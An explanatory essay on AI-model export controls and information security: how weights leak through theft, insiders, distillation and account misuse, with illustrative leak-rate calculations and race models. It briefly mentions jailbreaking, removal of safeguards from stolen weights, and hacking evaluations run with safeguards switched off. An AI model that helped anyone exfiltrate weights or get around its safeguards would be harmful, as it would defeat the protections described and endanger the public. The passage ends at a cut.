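# Whether export controls on AI software depend on information security, and what leaks do to them

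## What a software export control covers and how a model can leak

An export control requires a company to get government permission before it sends certain goods, software or know-how to a foreign country or a foreign person. Governments use these controls to keep militarily useful technology from rivals, or at least to delay its arrival. Most AI-related controls apply to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Since 2025 the United States has also tried to control AI models themselves, first with a rule on model files and then, in June 2026, with an order on access to two models from the developer Anthropic.

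Export controls on AI models are software export controls. A licence requirement binds a company that knows it is exporting something, but it does little against a hacker who copies the model, an employee who leaves with it, or a customer abroad who borrows someone else's account. Each of these is a leak, because the restricted capability reaches someone the government wanted to exclude. How much a software export control achieves may therefore depend on how well the developer guards its systems. People have argued about this since at least 2019, before any of today's leading models existed.

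### Weights, and the difference between a file and a service

A language model starts as a program with billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the program, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the model's predictions. The final numbers are the model weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the architecture, which is the plan of the calculations that use them, are together the entire working model. A file can therefore contain everything the developer's spending on chips, data and salaries produced.

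To run the model, a computer passes a user's request through those calculations and produces an answer, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) bases much of its legal analysis on this point.

A developer can make a model open-weight by publishing the weights for anyone to download, or keep it closed-weight by holding the weights on its own servers and answering requests over the internet. The requests usually go through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send them and receive replies. Users of a closed-weight model send prompts and get text back, but never see the weights, architecture or source code.

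A developer that hosts its model can log requests, refuse dangerous ones, close accounts and withdraw the model altogether, as Anthropic did worldwide within hours of the June 2026 order. It loses these controls if it publishes the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall a released model, and that users can get around its built-in safeguards by training it further or by "jailbreaking" it, which means wording requests to defeat its refusals.

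### How US export law works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 puts the US Commerce Department in charge of exports with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. A company first has to determine whether the regulations cover its item. *Part 734*, which defines their scope, covers most items: all items inside the United States, all items of US origin wherever they are, and some foreign products made with US components or technology, subject to a list of exclusions.

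That alone does not create a need for a licence, which depends on further rules about what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The Commerce Control List names the sensitive items and gives each a classification number. BIS can also send a single company a private "is-informed" letter saying that a particular export now needs a licence. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China, often ahead of a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

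Shipping or transmitting an item out of the country is an export. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A demonstration, an oral briefing or a site visit can count as a release, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. The rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that machines run and people cannot readily read.

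Weights are hard to place in these categories. Nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code, but they are the valuable part of a model. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology, and Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export law. On that reading, a control on a hosted model's weights mostly affects the developer's staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, because ordinary users have no access to the weights.

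The regulations don't cover unclassified software or technology that someone has made available to the public without restrictions, for instance by posting it on an open website. They also don't cover fundamental research that its authors intend to publish, but they do cover research results that a company decides to keep proprietary. An AI model can therefore be controlled while it is closed, but generally not once its weights are on a public site. The January 2025 rule on model files kept the exemption for published material, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticizes. BIS never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

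In two places, the regulations already make security part of the test for whether something is an export. One concerns encryption software, for which the exemption for published material is narrower. Making controlled encryption code available for download abroad is an export unless the person doing so takes "precautions adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer". For some products, the regulations specify that these precautions include a system that checks whether a foreign requester's internet address belongs to a foreign government, displays a notice about export law, and makes the requester confirm that no government will use the software. An intelligence service would have little trouble getting around these measures, though they would stop an honest official.

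The other, stricter provision lets a company send or store unclassified software abroad without this counting as an export, provided that strong end-to-end encryption protects the file and the company does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Passing on the decryption key requires the same authorisation as passing on the software itself if the sender knows that an unauthorised release will follow. An encrypted copy of a model on a foreign server may therefore not count as an export, as long as the key stays safe.

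For years BIS held that letting someone abroad use software without receiving a copy was not an export of that software. BIS (2009) advised a company that providing computing capacity over the internet fell outside the regulations, since the provider shipped nothing to the user, and that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) reached the same conclusion about programs that customers use on a server without downloading them, because the foreign user sends data in and gets processed data back while the software stays where it is. The June 2026 order broke with this position by treating API access as a controlled release, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented.

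### Why a file is harder to control than a chip

Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019), in *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, argued that a control works best on an item that is large and tangible and leaves the country through a few ports. They added that the controlling country and its allies must dominate the supply. Even if a country keeps its own technology secret, buyers can go to a foreign company that offers a comparable product. Export lawyers call this foreign availability.

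Chip-making equipment meets both conditions about as well as anything can. The newest lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns, cost $120 million per set, and equipping a whole chip factory typically cost more than $10 billion, according to Matheny (2019), who wrote to the Commerce Department as director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A few firms in democratic countries made nearly all of this equipment. A thief would struggle to move such big, fragile tools, and they are so expensive that the owner would notice the theft.

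Chips themselves are smaller and easier to smuggle. In November 2026, BIS added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a higher risk of diversion there. Still, a smuggler who gets a thousand chips out has only those thousand, which investigators can count, and a buyer who wants more has to find another shipment.

A thief needs to steal a model's weights only once, because the stolen copy can be duplicated at almost no cost. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit connection can transfer it in about four and a half hours. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. A government cannot get the copies back because it has no way of knowing how many exist.

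A thief needs chips to run a stolen model, and serving a large model to many users takes a lot of advanced hardware. A rival state under chip controls would therefore get less out of the model than its developer does. This limit helps somewhat in a contest between countries, but much less when a small number of uses could do serious damage, as with a model that finds software flaws.

### Six ways for a capability to get out

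Theft of the file is only one kind of leak. The table lists six, with what a developer's security team can do about each.

| Channel | What gets out | What a security team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Outside theft | Weights, code or documents that intruders copy | A great deal, though less against a well-funded state |
| Insiders | The same material, copied by people with lawful access | A fair amount: vetting, narrow access rights, logs |
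| Unauthorised use of accounts | Use of the hosted model by people whom the rule excludes | Some: identity checks, detection of stolen or shared logins |
| Distillation | Part of the model's abilities, carried by its answers | Some: detecting and cutting off suspicious bulk use |
| Loss of algorithmic insights | Know-how for training or running models more efficiently | Protect documents and code, but not what people remember |
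| Deliberate publication | The complete weights, to everyone | Nothing |

Theft by outsiders and theft by insiders both leave a full working copy outside the developer's control. They call for different defences because insiders have already passed the barriers that keep outsiders out. The law requires a thief who uses someone's password to copy a controlled file to have the same authorisation as an exporter, but thieves are unlikely to seek it.

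Unauthorised account use gives the outsider far less. The developer still holds the weights, the safeguards still apply unless the user jailbreaks the model, and the developer can end the access once it finds out. But this access may be enough for someone who wants one piece of working attack code.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it picks up some of the stronger model's abilities. It is hard to prevent because those outputs are also the product. Security staff can look for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic queries, but they can't withhold useful answers from everyone without closing the business. It is also legally unsettled whether the chance of distillation makes an answer a release of the model. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to the laborious reconstruction of source code from object code, and notes that this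 possibility never led the regulations to treat object code as source code. The comparison suggests that an answer shouldn't count as a release of the model just because it could be used for distillation.

Algorithmic insights are even harder to protect. A company can lock up code and documents, but some of the insights are in researchers' heads. Leung and colleagues mention the skill of fitting software and hardware together, and intuition about where the next breakthrough lies. A researcher who changes employers takes both along. A government could try to stop this by restricting who may work on AI, and deemed-export rules are a step in that direction. But more than half of the top AI talent in the United States in 2019 were foreign nationals, with the largest group from China, and shutting them out could hand their expertise to the competitors that the control targets.

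Deliberately publishing a model is a decision by the developer's management, often made for good commercial or scientific reasons, and not a security failure. The security team has no say in it, and only a rule about publication itself could prevent it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a model is published, export controls can help only at other chokepoints.

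### From Flynn's objection to Muehlhauser's list

In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked the public whether it should control exports of several emerging technologies, including AI. In one of the 245 comments it received, Matheny at CSET called software a poor target because of "the ease of illicit transfer and theft" and the difficulty of writing a clear legal definition of AI software. Matheny argued that a vague rule would make careful researchers share too little while others brazenly exploited the ambiguity. Insecurity was therefore already an argument against software controls, though Matheny gave it one clause and wrote far more about the harm to American industry.

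A year later, in CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) judged new controls on general-purpose AI software "unlikely to succeed". Flynn used that term for the free programming libraries with which engineers build AI systems, which is not how a reader would now understand it, and compared them to a machinist's shop that makes specialised tools. Most of these libraries were already public. The companies behind them wanted them to spread, since outside developers improved the code for free and new employees arrived knowing how to use it. Flynn observed that piracy is common even for expensive proprietary software whose makers try hard to prevent it. Companies that give their software away have little reason to try.

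Flynn did think controls were appropriate for finished products with a particular use, such as surveillance software, and believed existing rules already covered them. These products cost a lot to build, and their makers earn money by selling them, so the makers have a strong reason to limit copying. Flynn expected enforcement to be easier than for the libraries, "though still difficult".

The leading models of 2023 fit neither category. They were trained and finished, like Flynn's specialised products, but a single model could write code, translate and answer questions about chemistry, whereas Flynn had assumed that each trained system would serve one narrow purpose. Companies had also started to keep their leading models closed. When OpenAI, then a non-profit, held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 over fears of misuse, many researchers protested. A year later OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through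 an API and kept the weights, and by 2023 Anthropic and Google were selling access to closed models too. Flynn's test was whether the owner has a motive to protect the software, and by that test these models looked much more controllable than the libraries had. Keeping them proprietary also took them out of the exemption for published research. But this did not show that the owners could protect them, since Flynn's remark about piracy applied to software that companies do want to guard.

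In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board, published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser 2023), a list of policies that he thought would reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. The first was software export controls. The government would restrict the export "to anyone" of models above some threshold, such as those that took as much computing power to train as $1 billion could then buy. It would also restrict API access in some ways, because a buyer could use the model's answers to build a dataset and train a smaller model to similar performance. This technique, called distillation, does not require the model file, so controlling the file's export would not be enough.

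The list covers information security separately. Its fifth item would require "extra-stringent" cyber, physical and personnel protections for frontier models, starting during training, and its eighth would fund research on defensive security. Muehlhauser gave both items the same purpose, to limit *unintended* proliferation. The export control would deal with models that companies send abroad on purpose, and the security requirements with models that leak. Muehlhauser did not argue in the list that the export control depends on the security requirements, although the two fit together naturally. The only dependence he stated for security was on licensing, on the grounds that security requirements are hard to implement unless the government tracks who is developing frontier models.

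Muehlhauser called the ideas tentative, said none had received enough scrutiny, and wrote that the post should not convince anyone. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the list in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) but disagreed with it. A comment under Lizka's *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)* (2023), a forum copy of the list, quotes his reply on restricting API access. Cowen asked "to whom?" the restriction would apply, whether it would cover everyone who might be a Chinese spy, and whether Muehlhauser also wanted to ban open source. The question of whom to restrict became a practical problem when the June 2026 order barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut everybody out.

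## Why a control needs security, and how much

Muehlhauser listed export controls and security requirements side by side, without saying whether the controls would work if the security failed. The argument that they would not has four steps:

1. A licence rule stops transfers by the people and companies that obey it.
2. Someone who steals a model, or uses it under a false name, does not apply for a licence.
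3. The rule therefore keeps a capability from its target only while every other way of getting it stays shut.
4. For an AI model, the developer's security has to keep most of those other ways shut.

If all of this holds, restricting exports of a badly guarded model mostly inconveniences honest customers. Each step needs some qualification, though.

Among people who obey it, an export rule prevents only the exports they would otherwise have made. Dagher (2026) reports in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that US firms that build training data for AI have been selling it to Chinese labs, and thinks the government could stop the sales under existing law. A licence rule could end this trade, but better security at the AI developers would make no difference, because the data is sold rather than stolen. Developers of closed-weight models already keep the weights from every customer, so a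 rule against exporting weights mostly forbids something they had no plans to do. The rule still matters for foreign staff and for copies on servers abroad. Beyond that, the main danger to the weights is theft, which the developers' security has to prevent.

The law also deters an employee in California, who can go to prison for copying the weights, more than a foreign intelligence service, which has little to fear from a US court. But an export rule adds little deterrence even for the employee, because stealing trade secrets was already a crime.

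A control doesn't have to close every other route to a model, because a borrowed account gives an outsider much less than a stolen model file does. If a few accounts are lost each month, the control may still deny outsiders most of the capability. But one stolen file can give that capability to the country that stole it and to others. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version at scale.

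Finally, a developer's security can't stop another company from publishing a comparable model or a rival from training one. Most software export controls therefore need security, but security alone isn't enough. A government can also use export controls to require security. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* notes that previously proposed export rules would have required companies to secure the models they store or train overseas.

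### How much time security buys

A simple calculation shows how security and lead time work together. Suppose a rival would need a time T to build an equally capable model without a leak. Suppose also that the restricted model leaks at a constant rate h, and that a single leak gives the rival everything. The chance that the model is still secret at time t is then e^(−ht). Denial ends when the model leaks or when the rival finishes its own, whichever happens first. Adding up the chance of continued secrecy from the start until T gives the average length of denial:

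expected denial = (1 − e^(−hT)) / h

The numbers in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured any developer's leak rate. At a rate of 0.1 leaks a year, the average wait for a leak is ten years, and at 2 a year it is six months.

| Rival's lead time | Expected denial at 0.1 leaks a year | Expected denial at 2 leaks a year | Gain from better security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.9 months | 2.9 months | 1.0 month |
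| 1 year | 11.4 months | 5.2 months | 6.2 months |
| 2 years | 21.8 months | 5.9 months | 15.9 months |

If a country's developers lead a rival by a year, better security keeps their model from the rival for about six more months. If they lead by four months, the same improvement adds only one month, because the rival will soon have its own model anyway. When leaks are rare, the time lost to them is roughly hT²/2, where h is the leak rate and T is the lead time, so at the same leak rate, a lead three times as long loses about nine times as much time. A government therefore has most reason to pay for security when its developers are far ahead.

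The two-year row matters for chip controls, which are meant to lengthen a rival's lead time. If a model leaks at a rate of 2 a year, stretching the lead time from one year to two adds only about three weeks of denial. At 0.1 a year it adds more than ten months. A country that restricts chips but guards its models badly may lose much of the time that the chip controls add. Muehlhauser also thought that hardware controls might be needed alongside some of the listed policies, but for a different reason. Controls on chip-making equipment help keep the supply chain from splitting, so that governments can later apply other rules to it.

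A model can leak through several channels, and if they leak independently, their rates add. For example, a model with a lead time of one year might have a total leak rate of 2, made up of 1.0 for outside theft, 0.3 for insiders and 0.7 for distillation. These figures are also invented. Ending outside theft would halve the total rate but raise expected denial only from 5.2 months to 7.6. Ending insider theft as well would raise it to 8.6 months. The remaining 3.4 months would come from stopping distillation, which, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out, requires entirely different defences.

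Each measure is also worth more once the others are in place, so it is hard to judge a security programme by its early results. If the developer stopped distillation first, while both kinds of theft continued, it would gain only 1.5 months. The real gain from closing one channel is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because a determined rival would put more effort into the remaining channels.

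### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats every leak as complete, but many are partial. Someone who distils a model gets only part of its abilities, and someone who steals a training document may save a few months of research. Leaks like these shorten the time the rival needs to catch up without ending the denial. The example above therefore overstates the damage by counting distillation at its full rate.

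A thief also needs computing power to run stolen weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country's power will depend both on how capable its AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. But The Cipher Brief describes a way to reduce the number of chips needed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used distillation to transfer reasoning abilities from its large R1 model into smaller ones, and a thief could do the same with a stolen model. The result would be weaker than the original but would need much less computing power.

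Stolen weights also become outdated as the developer trains better models. To keep up, a thief would need to steal repeatedly or keep hidden access to the developer's network, so one theft gives only a limited period of equality in a race for the best model. Ageing helps less against misuse, because a model that could design a dangerous pathogen last year can still do it this year. The thief may also use the stolen model for AI research, which would shorten the lead time for the next model.

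The biggest gap is that nobody knows h, the rate of theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. Some thefts may never become public, but even if all of them did, this would be fairly weak evidence that h is low. If thefts happened once every two years on average, the chance of seeing none in three years would be about 22%. At one a year, it would be 5%.

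### Whom the security has to stop

A developer can probably keep out most criminals with measures that a large intelligence service would get past. The security a control needs therefore depends on whom the government wants to exclude. The June 2026 order excluded every foreign national, from an allied bank's engineers to hostile spies. The policy institute RAND has sorted attackers and defences into a five-step scale. The main disagreement is over whether to try at all to stop the most capable states, which are at the top of that scale.

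Hendrycks and colleagues propose different strategies for superpowers and terrorists. Superpowers would deter each other, because each could sabotage any AI project that threatened to give a rival a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues consider terrorists and small rogue states too unpredictable to deter, so they want governments to keep advanced chips and dangerous models out of their hands. This is the main reason they want model weights secured.

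Hendrycks and colleagues call security that could stop a superpower "implausible". Closing every route for espionage could take years of extreme effort, and developers would have to let many of their researchers go. They write that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies, and that many of the other researchers would struggle to get a clearance. The remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the excluded researchers to take their talent abroad, which would damage the American lead that the security was supposed to protect.

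They recommend defending against well-funded terrorist organisations and against employees who would release a model out of conviction. Developers would require more than a password to log in, give access to the weights only to people who need it, and run programmes to spot insider threats. The government would help them vet staff and share what it knows about attackers' methods. These measures are ordinary practice in other sensitive industries, so they are much easier to ask for than an isolated research site.

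If they are right, a software export control can't reliably keep a model from China once Chinese intelligence makes stealing it a priority. Their strategy is consistent with this, since it uses export controls for chips and information security for the weights.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) agrees that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years, so it recommends starting early. It suggests keeping a model's weights in a small number of places, such as the data centre where the developer trained it and perhaps a few others. The Cipher Brief calls for the government to help protect unreleased models from China, though it reports that some experts think today's commercial security products can't defend internet-connected systems against nation states. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers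 have publicly committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about publication than about theft by a superpower, because terrorists are more likely than states to make bioweapons and nobody can take back published weights. That makes sense if a superpower keeps what it steals to itself. But Chinese companies publish many of their best models, and one of those could be distilled from stolen weights. Terrorists could then download that model, so security designed only against them would have failed.

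Publication also limits what a developer can achieve by keeping terrorists out. A terrorist group will probably never train a leading model, so the developer's lead over it lasts until somebody publishes a comparable one. If that takes four months, excellent security delays the group's access by a little less than four months. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that keeping models from such groups is not a permanent solution. They want governments to use the time to strengthen critical infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, and they propose an international agreement against publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist.

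### What a leaky control can still do

*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, defends imperfect controls on chips. Smugglers get restricted chips into China, but in small, irregular batches, often at large markups and without warranties or updates. Training a large model requires steady access to a lot of matching hardware for weeks at a time, which the black market can't provide. Lenders and business partners also stay away because they fear the legal consequences. The brief concludes that controls "don't have to be leak-proof to work", because leaky controls still raise costs and cause delay.

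This reasoning doesn't apply very well to weights, because a thief with one complete copy needs no further supply until there is a newer model to steal. The record of earlier controls supports this. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Sherman (2026) finds that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

FDD's reasoning applies better to hosted models. A foreign user with a false account gets a metered service. The developer may close the account at any time, forcing the user to find another, perhaps from a reseller who charges for the risk. Distilling the model takes a great many answers, which means many accounts or a long time. A leaky control on access can therefore cause the same expense and delay as a leaky control on chips.

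Legal penalties still have some effect after a theft. A company that built its products on stolen weights would have trouble selling them openly in the United States, and its foreign investors and cloud providers would have reason to leave. An army or an intelligence service has no American customers to lose, so the penalties would protect the developer's business better than they would protect national security.

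### When a rival doesn't need a leak

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026) accepts that export controls buy time and impose costs, but doesn't accept that they can still determine who leads in AI. Innovation now comes from many countries, and much of it spreads through published models. This is the foreign availability objection. If buyers can already get a comparable product elsewhere, the lead time in the calculation is zero, and so is the expected denial, however well the developer guards its model.

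Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, base this case on what followed the June 2026 order. The next day, the Chinese lab Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model and advertised that any company could download it and run it on its own hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

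These facts show that customers have alternatives, but not that the alternatives match the restricted models. Z.ai can't have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so the order can have affected only the timing and advertising of its release. Usage figures also reflect price, and many users don't need the most capable model. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, takes the order's reversal after nearly three weeks as a sign that the order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities existed elsewhere. But Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards by then, which may be enough to explain the reversal.

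Test results are better evidence. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with those of leading closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports the results. One test asked the models to build working attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. Another test asked the models to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven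 times in ten.

Foreign availability varied a lot between tasks. Kimi K3 would have been enough for someone who wanted to attack a weakly defended network. If attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures, ten tries would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. Someone who needed new attacks on a browser would have gained much more from the American models. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison is closer to what a thief would gain by stealing the weights than to what a customer gets from an ordinary account. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap is real but narrowing, and caution that Kimi K3's overall score comes from a single benchmark.

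### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

A rival may also make the same discovery independently. This possibility became pressing in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced findings they wanted to keep secret. The companies reported in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on, in the course of testing models it had not yet released. These flaws are mathematical. They don't affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government about the findings, restricted access to them, and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

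*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs and the government had discussed the matter privately since the summer, and that Google had told officials of similar but lesser progress. The administration asked the labs to pause this research, but it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. The approach VandeHei describes relied on requests, but it had the same aim as an export control and depended on security in the same way.

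Findings like these are harder to guard than weights, because a mathematical method may fit on a few pages and a researcher can remember it. But using it may still take a lot of computing power. According to VandeHei, the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, responded to the government's warnings the day before the joint statement, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser 2026). The paper supports careful disclosure of weaknesses in systems that people rely on, especially while defenders need time to respond. But it opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of labs. The joint statement cites this argument and adds that "American labs are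 not the only research labs". Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

The separate findings partly support Goldwasser. If two companies independently found weaknesses within months, others could too. But the two are close competitors with similar methods and enormous computing resources, and a Chinese lab with fewer chips might need much longer. Outsiders also can't tell from the statement whether the companies found the same weaknesses or, without the dates, how far apart the discoveries were.

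In this case, the two companies need secrecy only until they finish moving their own systems to the newer standards. Both plan to do so in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the announcement. At the illustrative leak rates used earlier, the chance of keeping the secret for seven months is 94% with 0.1 leaks a year and 31% with 2 a year. If a rival would also discover the method independently at an average rate of once a year, the chances fall to 53% and 17%, and even perfect security would give only 56%. Organisations that switch later than the two companies need the secret to last longer.

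## What leaks do to a race: formal models and simulation games

The denial calculation measures a leak by how much sooner the rival gets the capability. A leak may also change how the leading developer behaves. A developer that believes it is a year ahead can delay a release for more testing. If it learns that a rival has its weights, it may decide that the delay is too risky. Poor security would then make the race more dangerous for everyone.

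Nobody can test how leaks affect a race on real AI developers, so researchers have built mathematical models of races and run role-playing games. The models' results differ on whether a race gets more dangerous when the trailing developer catches up, mostly because of a few assumptions.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Later researchers have extended the model. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins every team.

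A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much teams dislike losing to each other. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Overtaking is therefore worth just under s − D to the runner-up, since that is the chance that its AI would work. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up holds back as long as

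s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses s = D/e, or full safety if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the same formula.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.4, but its expected payoff from letting the leader win is already 0.4 (half of 0.8). If a leak cuts the lead to 0.1 and the leader stays at 0.8, the runner-up can win with a safety level of almost 0.7, which makes winning well worthwhile. To prevent this, the leader has to drop to 0.2. It still wins the race, but the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

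Some leaks do no harm in this model. At the same enmity, a leak that shrinks the leader's advantage from 0.9 to 0.6 still allows full safety, because full safety requires a lead of only 0.5. The formula depends only on the gap between the top two teams, so a leak to the fifth-place team has no effect on safety unless that team moves into second. An American developer with a close domestic competitor may already be cutting corners on safety, regardless of what a Chinese developer further back steals.

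That conclusion depends on every team having the same enmity. If enmity differs, the leader has to satisfy s ≤ D/e for each rival separately, so a leak to a more hostile rival can matter even when a less hostile one is closer. Suppose a domestic rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a foreign rival is 0.4 behind with an enmity of 0.8. Each would allow a safety level of up to 0.5. If a leak then halved the foreign rival's gap, the leader would have to lower its safety level to 0.25.

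Several assumptions make the effect so large. The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin, and that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by a full unit. In practice, some safety work, such as making a model follow instructions reliably, also improves the product. The model also assumes that there is a single finish line and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Nobody has measured D or e for real developers, so the model is some evidence of the effect's direction but not of its size.

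### Learning what a rival has, and acquiring it

Someone who steals the leader's model weights gets a working copy and learns how good the model is, while a spy who reads the leader's test results learns only how good it is. Having a copy affects a race differently from knowing the leader's capabilities, but people who argue about leaks often don't distinguish between these effects.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. Complete ignorance is always the safest. But AI developers know roughly what their own models can do, so the more useful comparison is between the other two cases, and which of those is safer varies. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give a 56% chance of disaster if each team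 knows only its own capability and 42% if they know both. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, it is safer for each team to know only its own capability, with a 33% chance of disaster compared with 42% if they know both.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, explain why a race can become either safer or more dangerous overall when states learn about each other's capabilities. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win.

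Their model also includes luck, so the state with the better performance is more likely, but not certain, to win. A number they call decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. With a performance lead of 0.1, the leader wins about 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 73% if it is 10 and over 99% if it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer than private knowledge does, except when decisiveness is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, because it is clear how research effort turns into results. That arguably describes language models, which developers have improved for years largely by adding computing power and data.

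Their main historical example is the American atomic bomb project, which went ahead partly because the US government didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Better intelligence about Germany would have removed a reason to hurry without giving the Americans anything to copy.

Acquiring a rival's capability is different because it makes the race close, however large the lead was before. The Armstrong model can separate the two effects if the leader's beliefs are allowed to differ from the facts. Armstrong and colleagues don't work through these cases, but their payoffs imply the following results for an enmity of 0.5 and an original lead of 0.4.

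| What happens | What the leader does | Who wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | Stays at 0.8 | Leader | 20% |
| A leak cuts the lead to 0.1, and both sides know | Drops to 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| The same leak, but the leader doesn't notice | Stays at 0.8 | Thief, with safety just under 0.7 | Just over 30% |
| No leak, but the leader wrongly believes there was one | Drops to 0.2 | Leader | 80% |

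If the leader never notices a theft, it loses the race, but the theft adds little risk because the leader doesn't respond by cutting back on safety. A false alarm is as dangerous as a real leak. Developers still have good reason to look for intruders, since a developer that finds one can close the hole. But a government warning about stolen weights could itself make developers hurry, whether or not the warning is correct.

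A leak can also let the loser cause a disaster. In their basic model, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that only the winner can use the technology. When they let both states affect the risk, they find that the race is more dangerous the more the loser's safety matters relative to the winner's. Safety becomes a public good, so each state benefits from the other's precautions and has less reason to take its own. A loser that steals a model file is in exactly this position, because it then has a working system of its own.

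### When catching up makes a race safer

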